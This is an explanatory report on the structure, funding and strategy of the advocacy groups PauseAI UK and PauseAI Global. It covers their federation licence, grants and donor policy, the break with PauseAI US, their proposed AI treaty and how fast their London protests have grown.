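# PauseAI UK and PauseAI Global: structure, funding and strategy

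## What are PauseAI UK and PauseAI Global, and who controls what?

PauseAI is an international protest and advocacy movement. Its members want governments to agree a binding treaty that stops every country from developing more powerful general-purpose AI systems until someone knows how to make them safe and keep them under control. Joep Meindertsma started the movement in 2023 on Discord, a group-chat service. Volunteers joined online, met in weekly calls and then set up groups in their own countries. PauseAI UK is the British group. PauseAI Global is the international body that coordinates the national groups.

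Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 funding appeal by Matilda da Rui and Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes. The first British protest took place the same year outside Google DeepMind's London office. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that the only two people who attended were its organiser, Alistair Stewart, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. By May 2024 PauseAI was coordinating protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of AI companies, and by that summer the movement had more than fifteen national groups.

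### The legal bodies

PauseAI Global is the trading name of Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation established on 13 February 2024. A stichting has no shareholders or members, so its board governs it. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists three board members: Meindertsma as chairman, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. None of them receives a salary. The foundation has ANBI status, the Dutch tax category for charities, which lets donors deduct their gifts.

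PauseAI UK Ltd, company number 15373608, was created on 28 December 2023, nearly seven weeks before the foundation. It is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits. It has no shareholders, and its members promise a small fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. Although the British group had its own company, it worked as a division of PauseAI Global for more than two years after the company's creation, and PauseAI Global paid the group's staff.

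William Baird appeared as director in 2024 and Miller uses the title now, but the title alone does not establish who sits on the board of PauseAI UK Ltd or who could remove its members. In British company law, a director is legally responsible for running the company, which must file the director's name at Companies House, the public register. Campaign groups also use the word for whoever leads the work, as Miller clearly does. PauseAI UK Ltd is probably the body now collecting donations, but this is an inference from its name and from Miller's description of the chapters as distinct legal entities that raise their own money.

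### From division to chapter

The movement already looked decentralised on paper before 2026. In December 2025 PauseAI described itself as one international entity alongside several national ones, and made the national groups responsible for strategy in their own countries. Most of these groups had their own websites and social media accounts.

PauseAI UK did not ask the public for donations, because it was part of Global, which met its costs. In 2025, PauseAI centrally advertised paid jobs leading its British and French chapters, along with posts for a policy director and a community manager. British staff also worked for the whole movement, organising its first two training conferences on Global's behalf, in London in June 2025 and in Brussels in February 2026.

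PauseAI Global's leadership was loose. About twenty people shaped its direction, and a different subset came to each meeting. Much of the decision-making took place in what da Rui and Fournes call "a sprawling Discord server".

That changed in December 2025, when Fournes became chief executive. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* describes his earlier work as a machine-learning engineer and then as director of PauseAI's French chapter, where he became a regular voice in the French media. Meindertsma stayed on the board. A small paid executive team replaced the twenty-person group, and senior volunteers and chapter leaders moved to an advisory council. In March 2026 PauseAI named three people on the executive team: Fournes, the organising director Irina Tavera and the communications director Jonathan Moody. They set Global's strategy, allocate its resources and coordinate the federation.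 Chapter leaders can advise them, but the team makes the decisions and answers to the Dutch board.

The federation followed within months. In the first half of 2026, Miller told prospective donors that the British, French and German groups, among others, were now its chapters. Global would give new chapters initial funding and coordinate work across countries, while established chapters would raise their own funds. Global's payments to the British chapter would stop at the end of June. Miller named one exception, PauseAI US, which worked independently and collaborated with the chapters only informally.

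The two organisations still overlapped in people after they split their budgets. Da Rui had joined PauseAI UK as deputy director by the time Miller wrote to donors, and a few months later she co-wrote PauseAI Global's appeal.

### What Global controls

Each chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, all maintained by Global. A chapter may add to these documents to suit its own country, but it may not contradict them. The Federation Charter, which Global wrote and adopted after the change of leadership, binds chapters to these shared documents.

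The Charter has force because chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that Global can revoke. A chapter that lost the licence would presumably keep its company, bank account and staff, but it would have to campaign under another name. That would be a serious loss for PauseAI UK. Miller counts the name's recognition and its prominence in search results among the group's most important assets, because they help people who become worried about AI find the group without advertising. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction.

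The licence lets Global expel a chapter, which is a drastic and probably rare remedy. As da Rui and Fournes describe it, the licence does not let Global dismiss a British employee or redirect British donations.

Global's other powers concern daily conduct. Every member signs the code of conduct, which marks who belongs to the movement. Local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, and chapters pass important or national ones to Moody. A leader of the German chapter said that difficult policy questions also go from the local group to the national leadership, and from there to Global.

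Control of the chapters' websites and social media accounts was still unsettled in mid-2026. Global wanted to own the domains and channels that chapters depend on, so that it could grant or withdraw their use. The problem stems from how the chapters grew. A guide that PauseAI still had online in February 2026 said new national groups should open their own social media accounts and could build their own websites if they preferred. Global supplied an email address and a logo template. This also affects the licence, because a chapter that holds its own passwords could keep posting to its followers after losing the right to the name, at least until the platforms or a court stepped in.

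Fournes and da Rui defend this structure as protection against drift. They argue that a movement run wholly from the top costs too much and has no grassroots legitimacy, while one run wholly from below loses coherence and is easy for outsiders to capture. They expect the first signs of trouble to be chapters whose messages depart from the core values, or newcomers who join to redirect the movement. A founding director of PauseAI Australia gave this worry some support in a reply to their essay, estimating that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI.

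In another reply to the essay, someone who had attended the February march in London complained that PauseAI's speaker there had not mentioned extinction, and asked whether the Australians might advise the British. An Australian volunteer answered that a colleague would raise it at the federation's international meetings. Nobody in the exchange mentioned the Charter or the licence. Chapters seem to handle ordinary disagreements over emphasis by talking to each other first.

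### What chapters decide alone

Da Rui and Fournes write that chapters "decide almost everything else for themselves". In practice that covers national strategy, lobbying, events, local groups and most media work. The German chapter issued its own public statement in favour of red lines for AI, which 152 professors signed. The French chapter collected pledges from candidates in municipal elections and has staff on its own payroll. PauseAI UK picks which British bills to try to amend.

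Global's documents differ on how much freedom national groups have. The February guide says PauseAI expects them to follow its theory of change and its communication and growth strategies, but also to adapt the strategy to local conditions. In the guide, PauseAI promises "coaching and monitoring" to keep the groups aligned. The March 2026 organisation page describes more control, with Tavera responsible for managing the national directors.

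How much control that management gives Global depends on who funds PauseAI UK. While Global paid the British salaries, it had an employer's influence over the group, regardless of the organisation chart. A chapter that earns its own income can decline Global's advice. Now that the funding has ended, Global can rely only on the shared documents, the name and persuasion, unless it also holds formal rights in PauseAI UK Ltd, such as the power to appoint directors. Any future grant would restore some of its old influence.

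### The break with PauseAI US

The limits of this structure became clear in a dispute with PauseAI US, which is not part of it. PauseAI US is an American charity led by Holly Elmore, with its own donors and a staff of three in mid-2026. It campaigns for the same treaty, but expects most of its benefit to come from "moving the Overton window", or widening the range of policies that people consider respectable.

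The two organisations were once much closer. In 2024 PauseAI listed Elmore as the leader of its international protest team. Felix De Simone, now Elmore's colleague at PauseAI US, led the lobbying team and the "oversight" team, which managed all the others. After Fournes took over as chief executive, a PauseAI page still gave PauseAI US as its example of a national organisation within the network.

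By mid-2026 Global was trying to distinguish itself from PauseAI US. Da Rui and Fournes opened their appeal with a note that it did not concern the US organisation. Several readers thought this inadequate. One predicted that each organisation would get credit and blame for the other's actions as long as they shared a name, whatever disclaimers they issued. Dave Kasten called the account of the movement's history incomplete. Elmore had repeatedly attacked him online for attending a conference where employees of the AI company Anthropic were present. Kasten had asked both organisations several times to stand up against such attacks, and wrote that both had refused.

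The quarrel was over Elmore's manner towards people who work for AI companies or associate with those who do. Elmore wrote that "my tweets do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". Elmore believes that it is wrong to work for the companies, defend them or have friends with a stake in them, and that no polite phrasing will make that criticism welcome. In an essay, Elmore also raised the prospect of Nuremberg-style trials for AI developers.

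In about late August 2026 Fournes emailed PauseAI's supporters to announce that PauseAI officially disendorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. Fournes argued that campaigners should point out harmful actions, but that attacking people's character conflicts with the movement's commitment to nonviolence. The movement could not win by vilifying people it hoped to negotiate with, or build broad support by shaming people. Fournes also had a tactical reason. The AI safety community, meaning the researchers and organisations that work on the dangers of AI, seemed to be growing more open to a pause, and Global wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds.

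Earlier in 2026, PauseAI had already called for a community that is "open, respectful and welcoming" in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, a statement condemning attacks on the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and his home.

According to a participant in the argument that followed the email, Elmore favours confrontation because AI may soon kill everyone and polite criticism is too easy to ignore, while an angry exchange may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. By this account, public callouts also bring in donations and recruits. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that this kind of moral condemnation had worked well in animal advocacy, the movement Elmore came from.

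Some of the sharpest criticism of the email came from people who objected to its principle but had no wish to defend Elmore's behaviour. Judging character is part of how people decide whom to trust, and one critic called it absurd to class such judgments as a form of violence. A rule that permits criticism of actions but forbids conclusions about character is also hard to apply, because actions are the best evidence of character. Another critic proposed judging statements by their accuracy instead. If Elmore had said false things about Kasten, the problem was that they were false, and the remedy was accuracy. Similarly, an exaggerated claim about AI risk would not be a reason to forbid strong claims about it.

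The best defence of Global's rule is that when an organisation officially judges someone's character, thousands of supporters may repeat that judgment as the party line, though none of them can verify it. An organisation can check whether a company broke a promise, but it has no comparable way to check motives, and its members will disagree about them. On this view, Elmore could say things as an individual that PauseAI US should not say officially, but Elmore had declined to separate the two roles. This argument supports restraint in official statements, but not the email's wider claim that attacks on character violate nonviolence, which remains the weakest part of Global's reasoning.

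The Nuremberg comparison divided readers along similar lines. Some took it as an indirect call for state violence, because it suggested punishing people under laws that did not exist when they acted. Others answered that a trial is the lawful alternative to violence, and that anyone who believes a company is endangering humanity should want a court to examine the matter.

Fournes disendorsed the leaders of PauseAI US but did not take away their name, probably because he could not, though this is an inference. The revocable licence binds chapters, and PauseAI US was not one. Its leaders were using the name before the federation existed. To recover it, Global would probably have needed Elmore's agreement or a US trademark case, when its own money was due to run out in October. A public statement cost nothing. It also matched a safeguard in da Rui and Fournes's appeal, to dissociate publicly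 from anyone who advocates violence, although Elmore's alleged offence was different.

The wording also supports this reading. Fournes named the current leadership, which left room for a reconciliation under new leaders, and the email explicitly welcomed supporters based in the United States. One commenter suspected that Global was also anxious to reassure large funders whom PauseAI US had angered. Global was short of money at the time, which is consistent with that suspicion, but the suspicion rests on the commenter's account of what funders had told Global.

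Global could have ended the confusion by renaming itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of human extinction from AI, thought Global had legitimate reasons to cut ties and said that in its position he would probably change the name to do so. Renaming would have meant giving up the name recognition that Miller's plans for Britain depend on, and asking every chapter to start again under a new name.

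The shared name caused problems in Britain too. After the email, one person wrote that they had worried about joining PauseAI UK because, from the outside, the whole movement seemed to endorse Elmore's approach, and its hostility seemed a poor basis for negotiating an international treaty. They said they had spoken to "quite a few" others with similar thoughts. One person's account, with a second-hand report of others' views, doesn't show how many recruits the British chapter lost. Miller had no authority over Elmore and could have done little about the problem.

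## Who pays for PauseAI UK?

PauseAI Global paid all of PauseAI UK's costs until mid-2026, so the company behind the British group held almost nothing. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, a summary of the company's official filings, lists its last reported current assets (cash and assets it expects to turn into cash within a year) as £557. The latest accounts, which run to 31 December 2025, reveal little about income or spending because they use the short form that the law allows very small companies.

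The British group also cost little for most of that time. Miller joined PauseAI's first protest in May 2023 and volunteered for two and a half years before being paid, so the first salary came in late 2025. Global probably paid its British director for less than a year before the money stopped.

### The summer appeal

In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, posted on 5 June, Miller (2026) put the cost of all staff and activities at about £100,000 a year. PauseAI UK would have no money to keep operating once Global's payments stopped at the end of June.

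One reader thought Miller's post should have given its most important news more prominence, and asked whether the group had a month to raise £25,000, a quarter of its annual costs. Miller replied that the group needed to fund itself from the end of June, at around £100,000 a year. Individuals had given about £5,000 since the post went up.

By early July the group was also asking for money on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to a project and get it back if the project doesn't reach its minimum. PauseAI UK reported there that it had raised around £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members of its community, a total that probably includes the £5,000. It had enough money to last about three months at minimal spending and wanted the new money for salaries and core costs.

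At the full rate of £100,000 a year, £13,000 lasts a little under seven weeks, so three months of runway implies deep cuts. If the £13,000 was all the group had, minimal spending came to about £4,300 a month, roughly half the normal budget. The pace of giving was more encouraging, as £13,000 every two months would total £78,000 a year. But the first donors to an emergency appeal are usually those closest to the cause, and they may not give again two months later.

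The appeal's final total is unclear. PauseAI UK's donor policy, written after the group began raising its own money, mentions an urgent need to grow and hire. That suggests the group had raised, or expected to raise, more than it needed to keep operating.

Miller conceded to a sympathetic critic that PauseAI would continue in some form without funding. On this view, donors should ask how much bigger the protests would be with their money, and whether another group could do more with it. Miller guessed that PauseAI UK had a 20% chance of gathering 10,000 dedicated volunteers (people who give five hours a month) before AI transforms the world, and that a staff of ten would raise this to about 50%. The group had perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably turn up when asked, so reaching 10,000 would require enormous growth.

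### Global's own shortage

Global was short of money too. In their appeal, da Rui and Fournes said its total budget since 2023 had been under $600,000 and that they expected it to run out of money in October 2026.

They set out what Global would do at three levels of annual funding. With $300,000, it would survive, keeping its executive team and holding two training conferences a year. With about $1 million, it would hire an operations director, a policy director, two regional organisers and a fundraiser, so that it was "never again one grant away from closing". It could also give new chapters meaningful starting money and support existing ones. With $3.5 million, it would employ five regional organisers, run its first paid campaigns and place senior public affairs staff in key places such as Britain and the EU. It would also increase its funding for chapters roughly tenfold.

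These figures help explain why Global stopped paying for PauseAI UK. At about $1.30 to the pound, the UK budget is $130,000 a year, more than two fifths of the $300,000 Global needed just to survive. Global could hardly have kept both its executive team and the UK staff on that amount.

PauseAI had given chapters low priority before. When it wrote an older, undated roadmap, it had about €90,000 in the bank and relied almost entirely on volunteers. It planned some help for national groups even without new funding, but would budget more for chapters, and for finding people to lead them, only in its best-funded scenario, of €1.2 million or more.

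The Dutch foundation's accounts should eventually show how much it spent on PauseAI UK. The foundation's first bookkeeping period ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and PauseAI promised an annual report by the end of June 2026.

### The autumn grants

Global's prospects improved greatly in the autumn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the assessment of grant applications for wealthy donors, recommended that PauseAI Global receive $1,017,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The total, about $1.5 million, is at least two and a half times everything Global had spent since 2023. It would fund five years at the survival level or eighteen months of the $1 million plan.

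The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* scheduled the main recommendations for September and payment before the end of the year, so the money could have arrived after Global's October deadline. Global may have received one of the fund's quicker "speculation grants" in the meantime. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications the fund assessed had received one.

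Global also applied in an unusually generous year. The fund had expected its main round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but the total came to $63.64 million. The announcement named Tallinn as the only funder, so much of the increase presumably came from Moskovitz. Global can't count on a similar grant every year, and an organisation that depends on one funding round might still have to close if it loses a single grant.

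The fund recommended nothing for PauseAI UK, which may not have applied, since Global was still paying PauseAI UK's bills when applications closed on 22 April. The fund also requires non-profit applicants to have charity status or a host organisation that has it, and PauseAI UK has no registered charity because it engages in political activity. PauseAI Deutschland got round a similar problem by using Global's Dutch foundation as the receiving charity, and the fund recommended $38,000 for it. PauseAI UK could try the same arrangement, although Global would then be handling its money again.

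These grants are hard to reconcile with what one commenter wrote during the argument over Global's break with PauseAI US. The commenter said that the fund had blocked all money for advocacy and for anything resembling "calls for violence", under a definition that included even jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. According to the commenter, the fund had more or less told Global that it could not have a grant.

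The fund's published rules for 2026 do not ban advocacy, and the fund invites applications for policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy for animals, though in separate rounds from the one that funded Global. The $1.5 million is stronger evidence, because Global's whole purpose is to campaign for a treaty. The commenter's claim is wrong about the fund's position by the autumn, though the commenter could have been describing an earlier refusal or a restriction that the fund later dropped.

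Fournes's email disendorsing the leaders of PauseAI US went out shortly before the fund was due to announce its recommendations, and PauseAI US received none in that round. The timing alone can't show that the email affected this result or the grant, since the assessment had already been running for months. Another funder, the Future of Life Institute, did support PauseAI US. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, published in May, for public awareness and community work. That grant from the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, was larger than PauseAI UK's annual budget.

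The surge of new supporters in September came too late to have prompted Global's application. The new supporters may have made small donations, but it is unclear how much either organisation received. A thousand people giving £8.50 a month would cover PauseAI UK's whole budget.

### Anonymous donors

Much of the money offered to PauseAI UK comes from donors who do not want to be named publicly. PauseAI UK would prefer to publish every donation, but decided that "beggars can't be choosers". PauseAI Global is more open, and refers readers of its donation page to a list of donors and the amounts they gave.

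PauseAI UK lets donors stay anonymous to the public but not to the organisation. Anyone giving more than £1,000 must supply a name, an email address and a country of residence. PauseAI UK then checks whether the person is under sanctions, holds a prominent political position or is notorious for another reason. It is mainly concerned about gifts above £10,000, but the checks start at £1,000 because a donor could split a large gift into smaller payments.

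Donors who give more than £10,000 must also state their nationality, the name on the account and where the money comes from. PauseAI UK asks them whether they are acting for anyone else, including a foreign power, and whether they will remain solvent after the gift. These donors must declare any major financial interest in AI, apart from broad holdings such as index funds.

The board then decides whether to accept the money. A stake in an AI company does not normally rule a donor out, but the gift must come without conditions, and PauseAI UK will return it if the donor tries to influence strategy. The same policy applies to advisers who recommend grants for rich donors to make, since an influential adviser's recommendation can almost guarantee a donation.

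The policy gives several legitimate reasons for secrecy. An employee of an AI company might fear retaliation at work. Someone who also supports political candidates might worry that the industry's campaign funds would attack them. Others give to think tanks that prefer not to be associated with protesters, or don't want other charities asking them for money.

But secrecy also makes it easier to suspect PauseAI UK of being an astroturf campaign, a supposed grassroots movement that serves a hidden backer. That backer might be an investor paying it to attack a rival company, someone betting against AI shares who wants a pause to lower their price, or a shareholder who wants campaigners to advertise how powerful AI is. It might also be an AI company seeking regulation that suits it, or a foreign government hoping that British rules will hold Britain back.

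PauseAI UK rejected the idea of hiding donors' identities from its own staff to prevent favours, because outsiders couldn't confirm that the staff really didn't know who the donors were.

The policy it chose has the same difficulty, because outsiders can't see donors' answers and have to trust the board. PauseAI UK names four board members: Miller; David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists; Jonathan Bostock, an AI alignment researcher; and Meindertsma, who also chairs Global's Dutch board. All are long-standing PauseAI members, and only Miller has ever received pay from the movement. They have good reason to protect its reputation, but they also want it to have money. An independent reviewer would offer more assurance by inspecting the records and publishing a short statement that names no one.

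It is also unclear whether the board that approves donations is the company's legal board. CorpSignals lists only one director of PauseAI UK Ltd, apparently Baird, though the company may have changed its directors since that summary.

PauseAI UK wants people to see a pause as common sense, but it also admits that anonymous donors make the idea look like something respectable people can't support in public. Secrecy also makes it harder to get fundraising advice. Advisers want to know whom the group has already approached, but if it names the people who refused, others may work out who accepted.

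PauseAI UK will accept donations from people who work at AI companies. In its policy, it argues that some of their jobs may help the cause, and that good motives are enough to make a gift welcome. Elmore, by contrast, regards working for the companies as wrong. The policy lets PauseAI UK raise money from people who have high salaries and know the risks closely.

### The French example

PauseAI France is the most obvious model for PauseAI UK. Da Rui and Fournes call it the federation's first self-sustaining chapter. It has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and it launched ten local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026.

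Membership fees probably don't explain all of this. A hundred people paying €10 a month would bring in €12,000 a year, well short of one full-time salary in France. Unless its members pay far more than that, the chapter must also have larger donors or grants. It also benefited from work that wouldn't appear in a budget, since Fournes worked for PauseAI full-time without pay for two years and spent most of that time building the French chapter. Miller's years of volunteering helped PauseAI UK in a similar way, but the UK group now has salaries to pay.

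A base of regular members would still suit PauseAI UK better than a few large anonymous gifts. It would reduce suspicion of hidden backers, and the loss of any one donor would matter less. It would also show politicians that people care enough about the issue to pay for a campaign.

### Separate budgets, shared donors

Separate fundraising lets British supporters pay for British work, and means a failed grant application in the Netherlands need not close the London office. But the two organisations started out with overlapping donors. In mid-2026 both were appealing to people in the AI safety community, so anyone with a few thousand pounds to give had to choose between them.

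PauseAI US sought donors in the same places. Under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, a reader said they had considered PauseAI US because its American charity status suited the account holding most of the money they wanted to donate. The fundraiser for PauseAI US replied there and offered to discuss a donation. British donors have no comparable tax incentive to support PauseAI UK because it isn't a charity.

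Fundraising also takes staff time away from protests and parliamentary work, and a small chapter has little to spare. Miller runs PauseAI UK while studying for a doctorate at Oxford. Global, by contrast, planned to hire a specialist fundraiser once it had $1 million a year.

Since the autumn grants, Global could pay for a full year of PauseAI UK with less than a tenth of its $1.5 million, and its plans at that level of funding include support for existing chapters. PauseAI also says that its foundation keeps no more capital than it reasonably needs to continue its planned work. The shortage that forced the British chapter to raise its own money has therefore eased, at least for a year or two, and if Global still leaves the chapter to raise its own £100,000, it will be by choice.

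## What strategy do they share, and how do they run campaigns together?

PauseAI Global and PauseAI UK both start from the idea that politicians need pressure from voters more than better arguments. Da Rui and Fournes illustrate this with an imaginary briefing in which a policy expert convinces a member of the European Parliament that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The member still does nothing, because acting would mean confronting a fast-growing industry and the member's voters don't write in about AI.

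Something similar happened at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support. One conversation is weak evidence, and a politician risks little by asking campaigners to win more public support first.

### From public concern to a treaty

The shared theory of change starts with people who already worry about AI. Da Rui and Fournes think there are plenty of them but hardly any belong to an organisation. Chapter leaders would organise them into a constituency by training volunteers who then train others. Most recruiting would go through friends and colleagues, because mass publicity rarely persuades anyone to take a controversial stand in public. They cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous American civil rights campaign. The study found that people who went differed from those who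 withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, not in the strength of their beliefs.

An organised constituency then changes how risky it is for a politician to act. Da Rui and Fournes expect politicians to notice how many voters write to them and how committed they seem, not how well they write. Wide support also protects a politician's reputation, since one who backs an unusual cause alone takes all the blame if it turns out badly.

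They don't expect steady pressure to be enough. They think a triggering event would bring a sudden surge of supporters and briefly make drastic measures possible, but only a movement that had already trained its organisers could use it. If some governments had adopted their own rules by then, others would find it harder to keep refusing, and a treaty would become feasible.

Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

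1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing
2. sufficient agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position
3. enough political will in several major powers to make non-cooperation unattractive
4. a technical and governance framework ready for use
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action

They say PauseAI can supply the public mandate, the political will in major powers and the capacity to respond to events. They leave elite agreement and the technical framework mostly to experts and policy organisations.

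The claim about major powers is the hardest to accept. PauseAI considers the United States and China crucial to a treaty, but in mid-2026 the federation had no chapter in either country. PauseAI US was not part of the federation, and da Rui and Fournes wrote that they had not yet built an organised presence in Asia. The closest they had was a volunteer group in India, which PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* announced in November 2025.

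They also acknowledge that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency supporting them. They answer that companies and states have far stronger reasons to keep developing AI. That seems right, but it also means they need a much larger constituency.

Global's public explanations don't entirely agree. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, an undated web page, describes the core problem as politicians lacking information and not having absorbed the danger emotionally. If so, good briefings should achieve more than da Rui and Fournes suppose. The page also describes a route to a pause without a treaty. Almost all the chips used to train AI depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, so a halt at any one of these companies would stop the whole industry. PauseAI calls this a "unilateral supply-chain pause". Yet da Rui and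 Fournes respond to the fear that China will win while the West pauses by promising that PauseAI never asks for a unilateral pause.

PauseAI UK puts less weight on persuasion. Miller thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI improves, more people become worried without any help from PauseAI. Other organisations already spend heavily on mass communication, so PauseAI UK concentrates on organising people who are already worried.

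### The treaty they want

In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public call for a pause, because some readers took it as a prediction that the pause would be short. PauseAI proposes that governments never permit the most powerful systems if nobody finds a way to make them safe, so the pause could be permanent.

PauseAI (2024) proposed an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would approve large training runs in advance and test new systems before release. Governments could check compliance by tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers.

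The 2024 proposal set its threshold at systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A system would exceed the threshold if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Several models had already beaten that score by then, and any fixed threshold would need frequent revision.

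The agency is now called the AI Safety Agency (AISA). The proposal would also let any sufficiently large group of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. The April 2026 wording extends the veto to the details of a deployment, including the instructions and values that developers give the system (PauseAI, 2026).

Miller argues that the veto would let countries that expect to miss out on the benefits of AI demand a fair share, and would let democracies stop an authoritarian state from deploying AI against its own people. Miller doesn't say how many countries a veto would require. If only a few were needed, they could withhold a useful technology from everyone, but a high threshold would leave the excluded countries with little to bargain with.

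Miller thinks all the major powers would have an interest in enforcing the treaty as long as nobody can build safe AI. Once someone can, AISA would control any superhuman system before its deployment and could use it to enforce the agreement. This would give one agency extraordinary power, and it is unclear whether the veto would also cover AISA's own use of the system.

PauseAI UK leaves detailed drafting to others, particularly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They concede that the political will to do so does not yet exist, and PauseAI hopes to create it.

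MIRI and PauseAI would distribute power differently, though. In MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an executive council made up at first of the United States and China decides by unanimous consensus, so either could block a decision. Britain would start without a seat. PauseAI wants a treaty-making process that no single country can veto.

### Why Britain, and what success would look like

The argument for campaigning in Britain is that it can influence other countries. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters, the second-largest offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and hundreds of AI safety researchers. It also held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, which da Rui and Fournes cite as the kind of meeting a pause treaty needs. Miller adds that the British public and politicians know more about the risks than those in comparable countries, and that London has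 consistently had the largest AI protests of any city.

Britain could plausibly bring governments together. It has much less power to make them agree, and the companies Miller names are American or American-owned.

Miller describes two ways PauseAI UK might succeed. In one, it has 10,000 dedicated volunteers and works like the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. Every MP has 20 volunteers among their voters, who write to the office and turn up together for meetings. After a serious AI accident, volunteers press every major newspaper to mention a pause treaty, and they protest daily wherever the prime minister goes until negotiations begin. Twenty volunteers for each of Britain's 650 MPs would take 13,000 people, not 10,000. The sugar campaigners also believed their own jobs were at stake, a motive most PauseAI volunteers lack.

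Miller's other scenario is a mass movement. Protests keep doubling every seven months until a major but survivable AI catastrophe frightens millions of people. PauseAI UK calls a march in Westminster, a million people come, and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations.

In June 2026 a sympathetic critic estimated how likely this was. If protests kept doubling, about 10,000 people would attend by February 2029, so a catastrophe would have to multiply the turnout by a hundred. The critic gave a 50% chance that the doubling would last, a 10% chance of a large enough catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the government would respond to the protest, which multiply to 0.5%. The critic would lower this estimate further, because a large protest might happen without PauseAI and Britain might not be able to deliver a treaty.

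Miller replied that the last two factors are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a catastrophe, and put the chance of the catastrophe at about 30%. If the government then had a 50% chance of acting, the result would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. But the critic had asked about a catastrophe big enough to multiply turnout a hundredfold, and 30% seems high for that. Both calculations also stop at a government's decision to act, and opening negotiations is still a long way from agreeing a treaty.

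For the lobbying scenario, Miller counted about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, in addition to the 100 or so who reliably turned up. Even if all 100 counted as dedicated, reaching 10,000 would take between six and seven doublings, or nearly four years at seven months per doubling. Starting from the 20 who helped behind the scenes, it would take more than five years.

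### Are the protests doubling every seven months?

The seven-month figure depends on who counts as a PauseAI protester at the February 2026 march, which PauseAI UK organised jointly with Pull the Plug, a group focused on AI's existing harms. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300, and Pull the Plug estimated 500. The critic counted only 150 for PauseAI, and put attendance at its earliest protests in the series at about 20 each. Growth from 20 in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 means doubling about every seven months, or about every nine if the final figure is 150.

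Miller thought 150 was too low because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people had come for both. Miller accepted, though, that 300 might overstate the trend, and said nobody should treat seven months as precise. Turnout depended heavily on the work that went into each event, and a protest in February 2025 was small because Miller had been busy.

PauseAI's next big march took place on 21 November 2026, 8.7 months after the February one. If attendance had doubled every seven months from 300, about 710 people would have come (300 × 2^(8.7/7)). Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported around 1,000 and wrote that PauseAI described the rally as its largest to date. CiudadCCS, a Caracas newspaper, also reported nearly a thousand in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and named PauseAI UK as the organiser.

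The best report of the march, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, confirms that PauseAI organised it and that people walked from the BBC to the entrance of Downing Street. It gives the turnout only as "hundreds", which could mean 710 or 950. The march is therefore evidence of continued growth, but the report doesn't show that turnout beat the prediction.

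Starting from the critic's figure of 150, the same rule predicts about 355 people in November, so a crowd of 1,000 would have been nearly three times the trend. The November crowd is also hard to compare with February's because the February march was joint. The November reports name no other organiser, and Pull the Plug held its own march with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion along a similar route two weeks later. November's crowd is therefore a better measure of PauseAI's own support.

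The surge came in September 2026, between the two marches. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked a protest outside Downing Street to Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's warning that there was a greater than 10% chance AI could kill everyone within a decade. IBTimes UK dated the protest to Wednesday 16 September, while Foot dated it to the Tuesday. Miller told Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". If so, the size of the November crowd may reflect one exceptional month more than regular doubling.

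The surge was also a small test of the triggering event in PauseAI's theory. Tens of thousands of people signed up, but at most about 1,000 marched two months later. Even if only 20,000 had signed up and every marcher was among them, no more than one in twenty marched. Many of the others may live far from London or prefer to write to their MP, but signing up is clearly a much smaller commitment than volunteering five hours a month.

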